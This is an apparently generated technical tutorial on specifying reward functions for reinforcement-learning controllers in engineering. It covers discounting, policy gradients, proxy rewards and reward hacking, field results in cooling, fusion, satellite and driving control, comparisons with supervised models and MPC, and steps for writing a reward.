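# Specifying Rewards for Reinforcement Learning Policies in Engineering

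## What a reward function is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives measurements, acts, and receives a number that scores the result. The reward function is the formula that produces this number. Over many steps, training adjusts the controller to increase the total of these numbers. In engineering, somebody usually has to write the reward function, and training increases the total exactly as that formula defines it, including through behavior that nobody intended.

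Reinforcement learning trains a policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), a set of graduate lecture notes, defines a policy as a rule that maps a robot's observations to actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and many papers call it an "agent". In each turn of the loop, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, the world (or a simulator) moves on by one step, and the reward function scores what happened. The score does not show which other action would have done better. This is the main difference from supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer.

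### An invented cooling plant

An invented example is the cooling plant of an office building, where compressors chill the water that cools the rooms. Every 15 minutes, a policy reads the room temperatures, the weather, the time, the plant's power draw and any message from the electricity grid. It then sets the chilled-water temperature and the number of compressors that run. It makes 96 of these decisions a day.

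The plant has three use cases, meaning operating modes that each need their own balance of priorities. During office hours the rooms are occupied, and comfort matters most. At night the building is almost empty, so the plant can idle or cool the concrete ahead of a hot day. Occasionally the grid operator asks the plant to use less power, and the rooms may get slightly warmer during the cut.

Its attributes, the measured outcomes that enter the reward, are these:

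- electricity, in kilowatt-hours
- compressor starts, because each start wears the machine
- degree-hours outside 21 to 25 °C, so that a room at 27 °C for half an hour adds one degree-hour

A reward function for the plant has to turn these into one number every 15 minutes, a step engineers call scalarisation. They usually do this with a weighted sum. The setting is invented but realistic. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a policy that sets the water flow through four chillers serving nine buildings at an Australian university.

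### Return and the discount factor

Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a run that ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^j R_{t+j+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. It can equal 1 if the task has a natural end, but it must be below 1 for a plant that runs for years, or the sum may grow without limit.

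Suppose the invented plant's reward is the negative of the kilowatt-hours it uses. Over three 15-minute periods on a warm afternoon, a steady plan uses 40 kWh in each period. Another plan cools hard in the first period and then coasts, using 60, 30 and 20 kWh.

| Plan | Rewards | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −40, −40, −40 | −120 | −108.4 | −70 |
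| Cool early | −60, −30, −20 | −110 | −103.2 | −80 |

For the middle column, the early plan's return is −60 + 0.9 × (−30) + 0.81 × (−20) = −103.2. Cooling early gives a lower reward on the first step but a higher return, which is why training uses returns instead of single-step rewards. The early plan's return is higher only if $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.78. At 0.5, the steady plan has the higher return, although it uses 10 kWh more.

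The discount factor is therefore part of specifying what the engineer wants. Lee makes the same point and warns against confusing the discount factor with the physical sampling interval. With 15-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one day ahead still counts for about 38% of its full value. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it counts for less than 1%, and training gives the policy almost no reward for cooling the building at night for the following afternoon.

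### How training uses the return

In a common family of methods, policy gradients, the policy network assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one of them. Training lets the policy complete $N$ runs, records what happened, and then moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

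As Lee explains, this average estimates the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. $G_i$ is the return of the whole run $i$, and $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability (for continuous actions, the density) that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$ of that run. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in parameters that makes that action more likely. Multiplying this gradient by the return makes the update favour the actions of high-return runs over those of low-return runs.

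Every return in the cooling plant is negative, so the formula makes each action tried less likely, especially those with the most negative returns. This still works on average, but it is noisy. In practice, a second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation, and training uses the difference between the actual return and that prediction. An action then becomes more likely when the return is higher than the critic predicted.

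The reward function does not need to be differentiable, as Lee notes, because the formula differentiates only the policy's probabilities. The reward can be a smooth curve, a count of compressor starts, or a penalty that switches on at 25 °C. This freedom is convenient, but it also makes it easy to write a bad reward, because the algorithm accepts any number.

Most algorithms need millions of interactions, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Ajayi and Udekwe, 2025). At one interaction every quarter-hour, a million would take more than 28 years, so nobody would train the cooling plant's policy from scratch on the plant. Engineers train in a simulator and transfer the result, or they train on logged data. Either way, training with the reward function usually ends before the policy reaches the equipment, and the finished policy runs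 without the reward function.

### Cost functions with the sign reversed

Control engineers have long written formulas of this kind, only they minimise them. The textbook case is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which picks the control law that minimises

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^\top Q x + u^\top R u \right) dt$$

where $x$ is the deviation from the target, $u$ is the actuator command, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights. Model predictive control (MPC) minimises a similar sum over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again. Put a minus sign in front of the cost of each step and it becomes a reward; maximising the expected return is then the same problem as minimising the expected accumulated cost. Lee's example is a robot that docks at a station, with a reward of minus a weighted sum of squared position error, squared speed and squared acceleration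 command.

An engineer with a trusted cost function can therefore reverse its sign to get a first draft of a reward. That draft may be incomplete, because MPC commonly handles hard limits as constraints separate from the cost, and a reward made only from the cost leaves them out.

Nor do reward and cost always match when both exist for the same machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, built both for a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The plasma tends to drift up or down, and a coil has to push it back. Their LQR cost penalises squared position error, squared velocity and squared coil voltage. The reward for their policy is

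$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

with $Z$ the plasma's vertical distance from the midplane, so that each step earns whatever error it removes. Without discounting, the sum over a run collapses to the starting error minus the final error, and everything in between cancels. Discounting is what makes an early correction worth more than a late one. Coil voltage does not appear in this reward at all.

### True objective, proxy reward and metric

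The true objective is what the designer and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the operators of EXL-50U, a large part of it is keeping the plasma from crashing. In one window of 251 discharges, 38% ended in such a crash, called a disruption, and vertical drift accounted for 77% of the identified causes. A reward for shrinking $|Z|$ is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the true objective and partly agrees with it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the hope behind every proxy that a policy which maximises the reward will also fulfil the designer's intentions. Testing whether it does requires a metric, a measure for judging the finished policy. A held-out metric is one used only for testing and not in the reward. In the invented cooling plant, tenant complaints could be the held-out metric.

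Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward without achieving the true objective. If the invented plant's reward measured degree-hours at a single thermostat, a policy could cool the corner around that thermostat and leave the rest of the floor hot.

Most gaps between reward and objective are less dramatic than that. In the tokamak work, for example, Xing and colleagues judged their controllers by settling time, peak deviation, accumulated error (with late errors weighted more) and coil voltage. In a simulation of a discharge they had not used for training, they compared the policy with the machine's usual PID controller, a standard feedback law that reacts to the error, its accumulation and its rate of change. The policy settled in 10 milliseconds, the earliest the scoring rule allows, against 77 for PID, and its average (root-mean-square) voltage was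 24.4 volts against 35.7. But its accumulated error was about twice as large, at 14.14 against 6.67 in the paper's units. When they added a simple correction for persistent error, separate from the trained policy, the accumulated error fell to 3.06, the lowest of all five controllers, and the voltage rose to 30.3 volts.

Which controller is better depends on the metric, and the reward alone would not have shown the trade-off. The reward also has no term for voltage, so the lower voltage was partly luck, and a retrained policy could lose that saving without losing any reward.

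### Where engineers use reward-trained policies in 2025 and 2026

Xing and colleagues then used the same policy for vertical control on the real machine, in more than ten EXL-50U discharges. The policy ran during set time windows, and the normal control system ran before and after them. In seven representative discharges, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, comparable to PID, with less actuator effort. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in a simulator for another tokamak, DIII-D, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues on a demonstration with DIII-D plasma.

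In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, which turns a satellite to face a given direction. On 30 October 2025 their policy, trained entirely in simulation, turned the 4.2-kilogram InnoCube and settled within 1° on all three axes after 114 seconds. They then trained it for a billion more steps at one decision per simulated second, or nearly 32 years of simulated time. The revised reward added penalties for fast rotation and for abrupt changes of command, the latter expressly to prevent reward hacking. The file uploaded to the satellite contains the network's structure and weights, about 105 kilobytes, but no reward function. On 17 December the new policy made seven turns in a row, settling in 44 to 96 seconds each time. A separate safety module was set to switch the policy off if the satellite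 spun faster than 20° per second. Djebko and colleagues chose the 1° test to match a threshold in the reward, so passing it shows that the training carried over to orbit but is weaker evidence that the reward was the right one.

Cooling is the field closest to the invented plant, but its evidence is harder to interpret. The reference point is still a pair of live tests described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane report energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward was minus the energy used in each five-minute step, and each test ran for about three months. The survey classifies the tests as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling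 as reinforcement learning until a public primary source establishes that a reward-trained policy controlled it.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a production data centre, using a policy trained on logged data. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes a policy that Silvestri and colleagues ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. In simulation, the policy had only matched an idealised model predictive controller on temperature control and had used 29% more energy. How successful such a policy appears therefore depends largely on the controller it is compared with.

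Few studies of reinforcement learning for buildings still go as far as testing it in a real one. The same review cites an earlier count by Wang and Hong that put the share at only 11%. *Building2Building* (2026) cites a 2025 review of more than a hundred field deployments of building control that found inconsistent savings and little reporting of integration costs. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also notes that simplified assumptions about occupancy or load inflate the savings found in simulation.

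Ter and colleagues describe a readiness scale that runs from 0 (simulation only) to 5 (a commercial product). The tokamak and satellite trials probably belong at level 3, real surroundings under controlled conditions, because they ran for short periods with another system ready to take over. The building trials ran for months and may come closer to level 4, where a policy has to cope with more varied conditions.

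## Choosing between a reward-trained policy and a multi-output supervised model

Reinforcement learning is a roundabout way to make a decision when the consequences of each option are easy to predict. An engineer can instead train a multi-output supervised model on past data to predict each attribute separately, then use a formula, called the decision rule, to compare the options and choose an action. Where this is enough, it usually takes fewer resources and is easier to check, so it makes sense to find out whether it is enough before writing a reward function.

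### From logged data to a decision

The training data are records of past situations. For the invented cooling plant, each record would hold the weather, the time, the room temperatures and the room setpoint, followed by the electricity used and the degree-hours outside the comfort range over the next few hours. The method then has four steps:

1. Shared layers of a neural network turn the inputs into internal features.
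2. A separate output, or head, predicts each attribute from those features. The plant needs one head for kilowatt-hours and one for degree-hours.
3. Training compares each prediction with the recorded value, which gives one error measure (a loss $L_i$) per head, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum $L = \sum_i w_i L_i$.
4. In use, the decision rule runs the model once for every candidate action, combines the predictions into a single cost, and picks the action with the lowest cost.

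The heads share layers because features that help with one output often help with another. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained one network to label the objects in a street photograph and estimate their depth. When trained on depth alone, the network had an average depth error of 0.640 pixels. Adding object labelling reduced the error to 0.573 pixels with the best hand-set weighting of the two tasks.

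Sharing one network across several outputs can also make some predictions worse. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that a shared network improved most predictions about a running game but slightly worsened the forecast of who would win (0.821 against 0.835, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025), a single network that reconstructed two overlapping handwritten digits did about 20% worse than a separate network for each digit.

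### Loss weights and reward weights

The loss weights $w_i$ control the trade-off in prediction accuracy between outputs. If two heads need the same limited capacity in shared layers, more of it goes to the head with the larger weight. The right weights depend on units and noise, as Kendall and colleagues point out. If the plant's meter recorded watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the squared error for energy would be a million times larger, and comfort would have almost no effect on training.

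Their remedy is to let training set the weights. For two numerical outputs, the network minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2} L_1 + \frac{1}{2\sigma_2^2} L_2 + \log \sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are estimates of the noise in each output, which training adjusts along with everything else. A noisy output gets a large $\sigma$ and so a small weight, and the last term keeps training from raising every $\sigma$ to make the losses vanish. In the street-photograph test, this lowered the depth error further, to 0.533 pixels.

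Newer results make it less clear that automatic weights justify the extra effort. Gama and Grassi compared fourteen such methods with equal weights. Equal weights performed about as well when the outputs were similar, but did worse on street scenes when the network had to predict three different things, one of them in fine detail. Well-chosen fixed weights could still match the automatic methods, but searching for them becomes impractical as the number of outputs grows. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, calculated noise-based weights directly and got results close to those of a brute-force search with less computation.

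Reward weights set how much one outcome is worth relative to another. Loss weights don't represent what the tenants want; they only affect how well the model forecasts each outcome. With unlimited data and a large enough network, loss weights would stop mattering, because every head could reach its best prediction at once. The two are easy to confuse because both multiply the terms of a sum. If an engineer triples the loss weight on degree-hours to get cooler rooms, the model will forecast discomfort better, but the rooms may well end up warmer.

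### The cooling plant with a decision rule

Suppose the hypothetical plant needs a room setpoint for a hot afternoon, and the model predicts the energy use and discomfort in the table below. Electricity costs €0.20 per kWh, but the engineer still has to set a price for each degree-hour of discomfort.

| Setpoint | Predicted energy | Predicted degree-hours | Cost at €4 per degree-hour | Cost at €0.50 per degree-hour |
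|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 30 kWh | 0 | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| 24 °C | 22 kWh | 0.5 | €6.40 | €4.65 |
| 26 °C | 15 kWh | 3 | €15.00 | €4.50 |

The rule picks 22 °C at a price of €4 and 26 °C at €0.50, using the same predictions and no retraining. It picks the middle setpoint at any price between €0.56 and €3.20, so an engineer who is confident that the price lies in that range does not need to know it exactly.

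This decision rule is a reward function for a single decision, with the sign reversed. The supervised approach therefore still requires someone to specify what matters. The operator can quickly edit these priorities because they are written as a short formula, whereas a reward-trained policy has them built into its network.

### Delayed effects, data, new prices and checking

The supervised approach is weakest when the benefit of an action comes late. In the earlier comparison of a steady plan with one that cools early, the steady plan looks better if the model predicts only the next 15 minutes (40 kWh against 60), but it uses 10 kWh more over the three periods.

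A supervised model could instead predict the total over all three periods. Because the old controller chose the later actions in the logs, the model would estimate the total if the plant takes a given action now and then follows the old controller. Choosing the action with the best predicted total usually improves on the old controller, but it does not find plans that also require changing later actions. Reinforcement learning can find these plans because it repeats the improvement as the behaviour changes.

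A reward-trained policy needs a very large number of interactions. *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trained a driving policy called DriveRL for about 52 billion steps, running 196,608 simulated worlds at a time on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. This required a fast simulator, built from 922,703 recorded driving scenes. A supervised model needs only records, but they have to cover the actions that the rule will compare.

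The supervised route is far more convenient when prices change. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared model predictive control (MPC) with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated heat pump. Fitting the MPC's thermal model took about 16 seconds, and the same model served every weighting of comfort against energy. Each reinforcement learning policy was trained for only one weighting, which took around ten minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Each weighting also had its own 128-trial search for good training settings. Reward conditioning, which varies the weights during training and gives them to the policy as inputs, removes much of this disadvantage.

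In use, however, a policy needed only 22 microseconds per decision, while the MPC needed about 4 seconds because it solves an optimisation problem each time. The difference hardly matters for a building controller that acts every 15 minutes, but it might determine which method to choose for a car or a satellite.

A model is also easier to check when it predicts measurable quantities. If the plant's model predicts 22 kWh and the meter shows 31, the engineer knows that the energy prediction is wrong. A policy outputs a setpoint, and there is no true value to compare it with. The thermal model of Liebeskind and colleagues had a typical error of 0.14 °C on the two weeks of data used to fit it and 0.25 °C on the following two. A low error on past data is only partly reassuring, because the actions the decision rule chooses are not a random sample of past actions.

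### How a decision rule exploits prediction errors

A rule that selects the action with the lowest predicted cost cannot distinguish a good action from one whose cost the model has underestimated.

Suppose ten setpoints are in truth equally good, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €0.50. The errors average zero for any one setpoint, but the rule picks the setpoint with the most flattering error. For $n$ options with error $\varepsilon_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overstatement is

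$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \varepsilon_i\right] = \sigma\, m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For ten options $m_{10} \approx 1.54$, so the promised saving is on average about €0.77 too high. With three options the figure is €0.42, and with a hundred it is €1.25. More choice makes the disappointment larger, even though the model is no worse. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

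In that example the rule becomes less credible but loses no money, because all ten setpoints are equally good. It starts to lose money when the predictions for some setpoints have larger errors than others. Suppose a familiar setpoint costs €5.00, and the model predicts this exactly. An untried setpoint costs €6.00, but its prediction has a standard deviation of €2.00. The rule picks the untried setpoint about 31% of the time and loses €1.00 each time. With ten such untried setpoints and independent errors, it picks one of them more than 97% of the time.

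This is the supervised counterpart of reward hacking, with the decision rule selecting actions that the model predicts too favourably instead of actions that the reward function scores too highly. Prediction errors also affect reinforcement learning, because training favours the actions that the critic rates highest, and some of those ratings are too high. To counter this, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates when updating them.

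A simple safeguard is to replace the policy's default action only when an alternative scores higher by a set margin. DriveRL has an optional search that compares the default action with up to 63 sampled alternatives. It scores each action by simulating five steps and adding the critic's estimate of what follows. An alternative must score more than 0.03 higher to replace the default, because a smaller difference may be noise, according to the Xiaomi team. With 63 alternatives, the search raised the average score over six driving tests from 93.01 to 93.57 out of 100, though it made no difference on one of the tests.

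Other defences are penalising uncertain predictions, excluding actions that are rare in the logs, or re-estimating the chosen action with a second model. Using a second model works fully only if the two models make unrelated errors, which is unlikely when both learned from the same records.

### Logs that lack the actions under consideration

Errors about actions that nobody has tried are the hardest to notice. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, encountered this problem in an occupied house in Indiana. They fitted one thermal model to a month in which the occupants turned the heating down every night, so the records showed the house cooling and warming again. Fitting a second model to a month with mostly constant setpoints was more difficult, because it is hard to identify what affects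 a temperature that barely changes. After further learning in the house, the second model had a negative value for solar gain, which would mean that sunshine cooled the rooms.

Records can also mislead when they contain the action. If the operators of the hypothetical plant chose 22 °C only during heatwaves, that setpoint would appear in the logs alongside high bills and hot rooms. A model with good weather inputs can partly correct for this, but deliberately varying the setpoint a little on ordinary days is more reliable.

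Once the rule is in use, its choices determine the next batch of training data. If the model wrongly predicts great discomfort at 24 °C, the rule avoids 24 °C, and the data that would correct the prediction is never collected. The same problem occurs in website feed ranking, where a network predicts clicks, likes and viewing time for each item and a formula weighs these predictions. An item with a poor prediction is not shown, so it gets no clicks. In both cases, retraining on the resulting data makes the model more confident but not more accurate.

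In the Indiana house, communication faults sometimes kept commands from reaching the thermostat. If the system logs such a command as carried out, a policy that keeps learning during operation learns from an event that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using a record for training.

Driving logs have the same gap. Each recorded scene contains only what the driver did, so if the driver went straight, there is no record of a left turn. The Xiaomi team measured how much this matters (results below).

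### Designs in between

The choice is not really between two methods, because several designs combine parts of both.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the oldest of these methods. Its model can come from supervised learning, and MPC then acts as a decision rule that looks several steps ahead. It can handle delayed effects up to its planning horizon, and prices can change without retraining. Its drawback is that it needs a good model. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) notes that, for a building, this requires either an expert's time or historical data that covers enough of the building's behaviour.

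Another design is decision-focused training, which scores a prediction by its regret, meaning the extra true cost of the action it leads to. Ordinary training penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the action. At €0.50 per degree-hour, for example, 26 °C beats 24 °C by only €0.15. If the model overestimates the energy use at 26 °C by 1 kWh (€0.20), the decision rule changes its choice, but the same error at 22 °C has no effect. Regret is hard to train on directly because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the choice unchanged, so practical methods use a smoother substitute. Predictions tuned to one set of weights may also be poor under another.

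Differentiable MPC applies a related idea to planning. It places the optimiser inside the trained network, so training can adjust both the thermal model and the cost weights based on the resulting actions. Mulayim and colleagues used one such controller, Ibex-RL, in the Indiana house. Its thermal model predicted temperature less accurately than their conventional MPC's (an average error of 0.64 °C against 0.41 °C, on data from different winters), but the two controllers saved similar amounts of energy.

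Return-conditioned supervised learning needs no separate decision rule. A model learns from logs to predict which action the old controller took, given the situation and the return that followed. The engineer then asks for a high return, and the model outputs the action that went with high returns in the past. This is as simple to train as any supervised model, but the high returns in the logs may have come from luck rather than good actions. If the plant's lowest-cost afternoons were those when half the tenants stayed at home, the model will reproduce what the plant did on those afternoons, even when the building is full. The model's output is also a guess when the engineer asks for a return higher than any in the logs.

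Imitation followed by reinforcement learning trains a policy to copy a trusted controller, then improves it with a reward. Ibex-RL began by copying the house's existing thermostat control from a month of data. Starting from a copy spares the occupants the random trials of an untrained policy, and the reward lets the controller go beyond what it copied. However, the policy is limited by the narrow range of behavior in the logs. Widening that range by disturbing the old controller would provide better data for a thermal model but make imitation worse. Mulayim and colleagues prioritized imitation, knowing that their model would be less accurate as a result.

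### Head-to-head results in buildings

Liebeskind and colleagues ran the cleanest recent comparison. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, one of the cases in BOPTEST, a standard set of detailed building simulations for testing controllers. MPC, SAC and DDPG all minimised the same sum of energy and weighted discomfort, using twelve different discomfort weights. The results come from three two-week periods outside summer, with five training runs per policy.

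When comfort was weighted most heavily, MPC, SAC and DDPG used nearly the same energy (2.16, 2.11 and 2.13 kWh per square metre), but SAC and DDPG left about twice as much discomfort (13 and 14 degree-hours, against 6.5 for MPC). Over the range of weightings in which all three heated the house, MPC had the better trade-off between energy and comfort more often than not. MPC did best in cold weather and SAC in the mildest period.

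Part of MPC's lead comes from better information. All three controllers received exact forecasts of the weather and the comfort limits, but the policies' forecasts covered only five points in time, up to 12 hours ahead, while MPC's covered its whole 24-hour horizon. Unlike the policies, MPC also received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, and it estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor. Real forecasts are imperfect, and MPC relied on forecasts more heavily than the policies did, so the experiment may overstate MPC's lead.

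For anyone writing a reward, the more useful result is that the choice of objective affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did, at least for this house. When Liebeskind and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with a requirement to stay within the comfort limits, energy use rose by 7% for MPC and by about 30% for the policies. Changing the algorithm changed energy use by 2% at most.

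That finding also casts doubt on older comparisons, because each used only one way of stating comfort per method. The comparisons that Liebeskind and colleagues list have conflicting results. In one study of homes that shift their electricity use, a policy achieved 62% of MPC's savings. In a simulated year, SAC saved 7.1% and three kinds of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. Reinforcement learning beat a linear MPC on systems that combine several energy sources, with realistic forecasts.

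The Indiana test is of a rarer kind, because people lived in the house. Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC in early 2023 and Ibex-RL in early 2025, for about a month each, and compared 23 days of each with 65 days of ordinary operation. After correcting for the weather, they found that MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and Ibex-RL saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4%). These intervals are too wide to show that either controller saved more than the other.

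Some of the savings came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9 °C in ordinary operation, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under Ibex-RL, while the occupants' stated preference averaged 19.5 °C. Corrected for indoor temperature as well, the savings shrink to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for Ibex-RL, again with no significant difference between them. The occupants complained of discomfort three times under Ibex-RL. On two of those occasions the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they wanted at that hour, so no choice of algorithm would have fixed the problem.

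The main argument for Ibex-RL is that it takes less labour to deploy. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for their MPC. They call the estimate speculative, and the original project took much longer. They point out that one engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, which is several years of energy savings in a typical home, so neither controller is close to paying for itself.

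Both controllers in that house plan with a learned thermal model, so the test compares two hybrids. It gives little evidence about a policy trained from scratch in a simulator.

### Head-to-head results in driving

Driving offers a sharper contrast because most driving systems are trained with supervision to copy human drivers. *DriveZero* compares DriveRL, which learned from a reward without copying human drivers, with earlier planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, safety, rule-following and comfort over 1,118 scenes. In one mode, the other road users replay their recorded movements, while in the other, most of the cars react according to a simple car-following formula.

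| Planner | Method | Others replay | Others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 76.95 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 82.80 |
| PlannerRFT | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.96 | 84.46 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based proposals, simulated and scored | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 93.12 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 95.16 | 94.25 |
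| Recorded human drive | None | 93.53 | 80.32 |

PDM-Closed scores within about two points of DriveRL on these scenes without any trial-and-error training. The gap is larger on a set of 272 hard scenes, where PDM-Closed scores 65.08 and 75.19 in the two modes and DriveRL scores 89.97 and 89.18.

The benchmark favours DriveRL, though. DriveRL was trained on an even mix of replayed traffic and traffic driven by a car-following formula, and the benchmark's two modes use replayed traffic and traffic driven by the same kind of formula. DriveRL's reward also covers much the same qualities as the benchmark's score. The human drive scores poorly in the reactive mode partly because it is a recording and cannot react.

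A more telling experiment holds the student constant. DriveRL needs an exact list of surrounding objects, which a camera does not supply, so the Xiaomi team trained a second network, also named DriveZero, to drive from camera images by copying example trajectories. They trained it with three sets of examples and tested it on NAVSIM, another benchmark scored out of 100:

- human trajectories: 93.92
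- DriveRL's trajectories for the same scenes: 93.61
- DriveRL's trajectories with additional destinations for the same scenes: 94.41

Replacing the human examples with DriveRL's made the result slightly worse. The gain came from using DriveRL to generate the actions it would take if the car had to go somewhere else, which the logs do not contain. The differences are small, and the team considers the benchmark close to saturated, but they suggest that missing actions are the larger limitation of the human data.

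This camera network is itself a supervised model with a decision rule, and reinforcement learning supplied its training examples. The network proposes 64 trajectories and predicts six scores for each (collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and correct direction). It then combines the scores with the benchmark's own formula and follows the trajectory with the highest result.

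Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan in *TerraTransfer*. Their teacher policy learned by driving among copies of itself for 2.4 billion simulated kilometres, which took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. They then trained a camera network to match the teacher's choices on 1.83 million recorded frames, without using the human drivers' actions. The network scored 0.490 out of 1 on 88 photorealistic simulated scenarios, compared with 0.452 for the best published system trained on human driving.

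That lead is fragile. The network scored 0.461 with 60% of the frames and 0.445 with 80%, so differences of a few hundredths may be partly noise. Xiong and colleagues also had to adapt two parts of the score because their policy outputs one action at a time instead of a planned path. In the most extreme scenarios, where other cars may deliberately hit the vehicle, their network scored 0.150 and the human-trained system scored 0.255. The simulator had no brake lights or hand signals and only partly supported traffic lights, so the teacher could not learn to respond to these signals, all of which appear in logs of human driving.

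### Which conditions favour which approach

| Condition | Approach it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The consequences of an action arrive within the period the model predicts | Supervised model with a decision rule | No simulator, and each prediction can be compared with a measurement |
| Early actions change what is possible later, and a good model exists | Model predictive control | Plans ahead and accepts new prices without retraining |
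| Effects last beyond any practical planning horizon, and a fast simulator exists | Reward-trained policy | Training on the return includes late effects |
| Prices or priorities change often | Supervised model or MPC; a policy only with reward conditioning | The weights stay outside the trained network |
| Decisions must take microseconds on a small computer | Reward-trained policy | The optimisation happens before deployment |
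| Logs contain only one habitual action per situation | Simulator training, or small deliberate variations before supervised training | Predictions for untried actions are guesses, and the rule seeks out the flattering ones |
| A trusted controller exists, and early mistakes would be costly | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | The policy starts from acceptable behaviour |
| Real situations contain cues that the simulator lacks | Supervised learning from real records, at least for part of the system | A policy cannot learn to use a cue that it never observes |

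## Writing the reward from the requirements

An engineer who has chosen to train a policy with a reward must turn the requirements into a formula. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List the people whom the policy affects.
2. Name the outcomes they care about.
3. Choose a measurement for each outcome.
4. Put the measurements into a common unit.
5. Set the weights, and decide which requirements are limits instead of costs.
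6. Fix when a run ends, how long a step lasts and how quickly later rewards lose value.

Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error rather than from the requirements, according to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Of the 24 experts he and his colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by training a policy, looking at what it did, adjusting the reward and training again. In a user study, 83% of experts scored each situation by how desirable it looked and reasoned poorly about what those scores would add up to over a whole run.

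### From people to measurements

The hypothetical cooling plant affects the tenants, the owner who pays for electricity, the technicians who maintain the compressors, and the grid operator. People tend to state instructions before outcomes, so the technicians might ask for fewer compressor starts. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) recommends repeatedly asking why each objective matters until the answers reach something fundamental. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to shortening travel time. The technicians want fewer starts because starts wear the compressors, so the objective for the plant is to reduce wear.

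Each outcome then needs a measurement that is available during training, and this is often not the ideal one. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) measures discomfort as the number of degrees the temperature is outside the range 20 to 26 °C. A richer comfort index would include humidity and air movement, but the testbed has no sensors for them, so a humid room at 25 °C is scored as having no discomfort.

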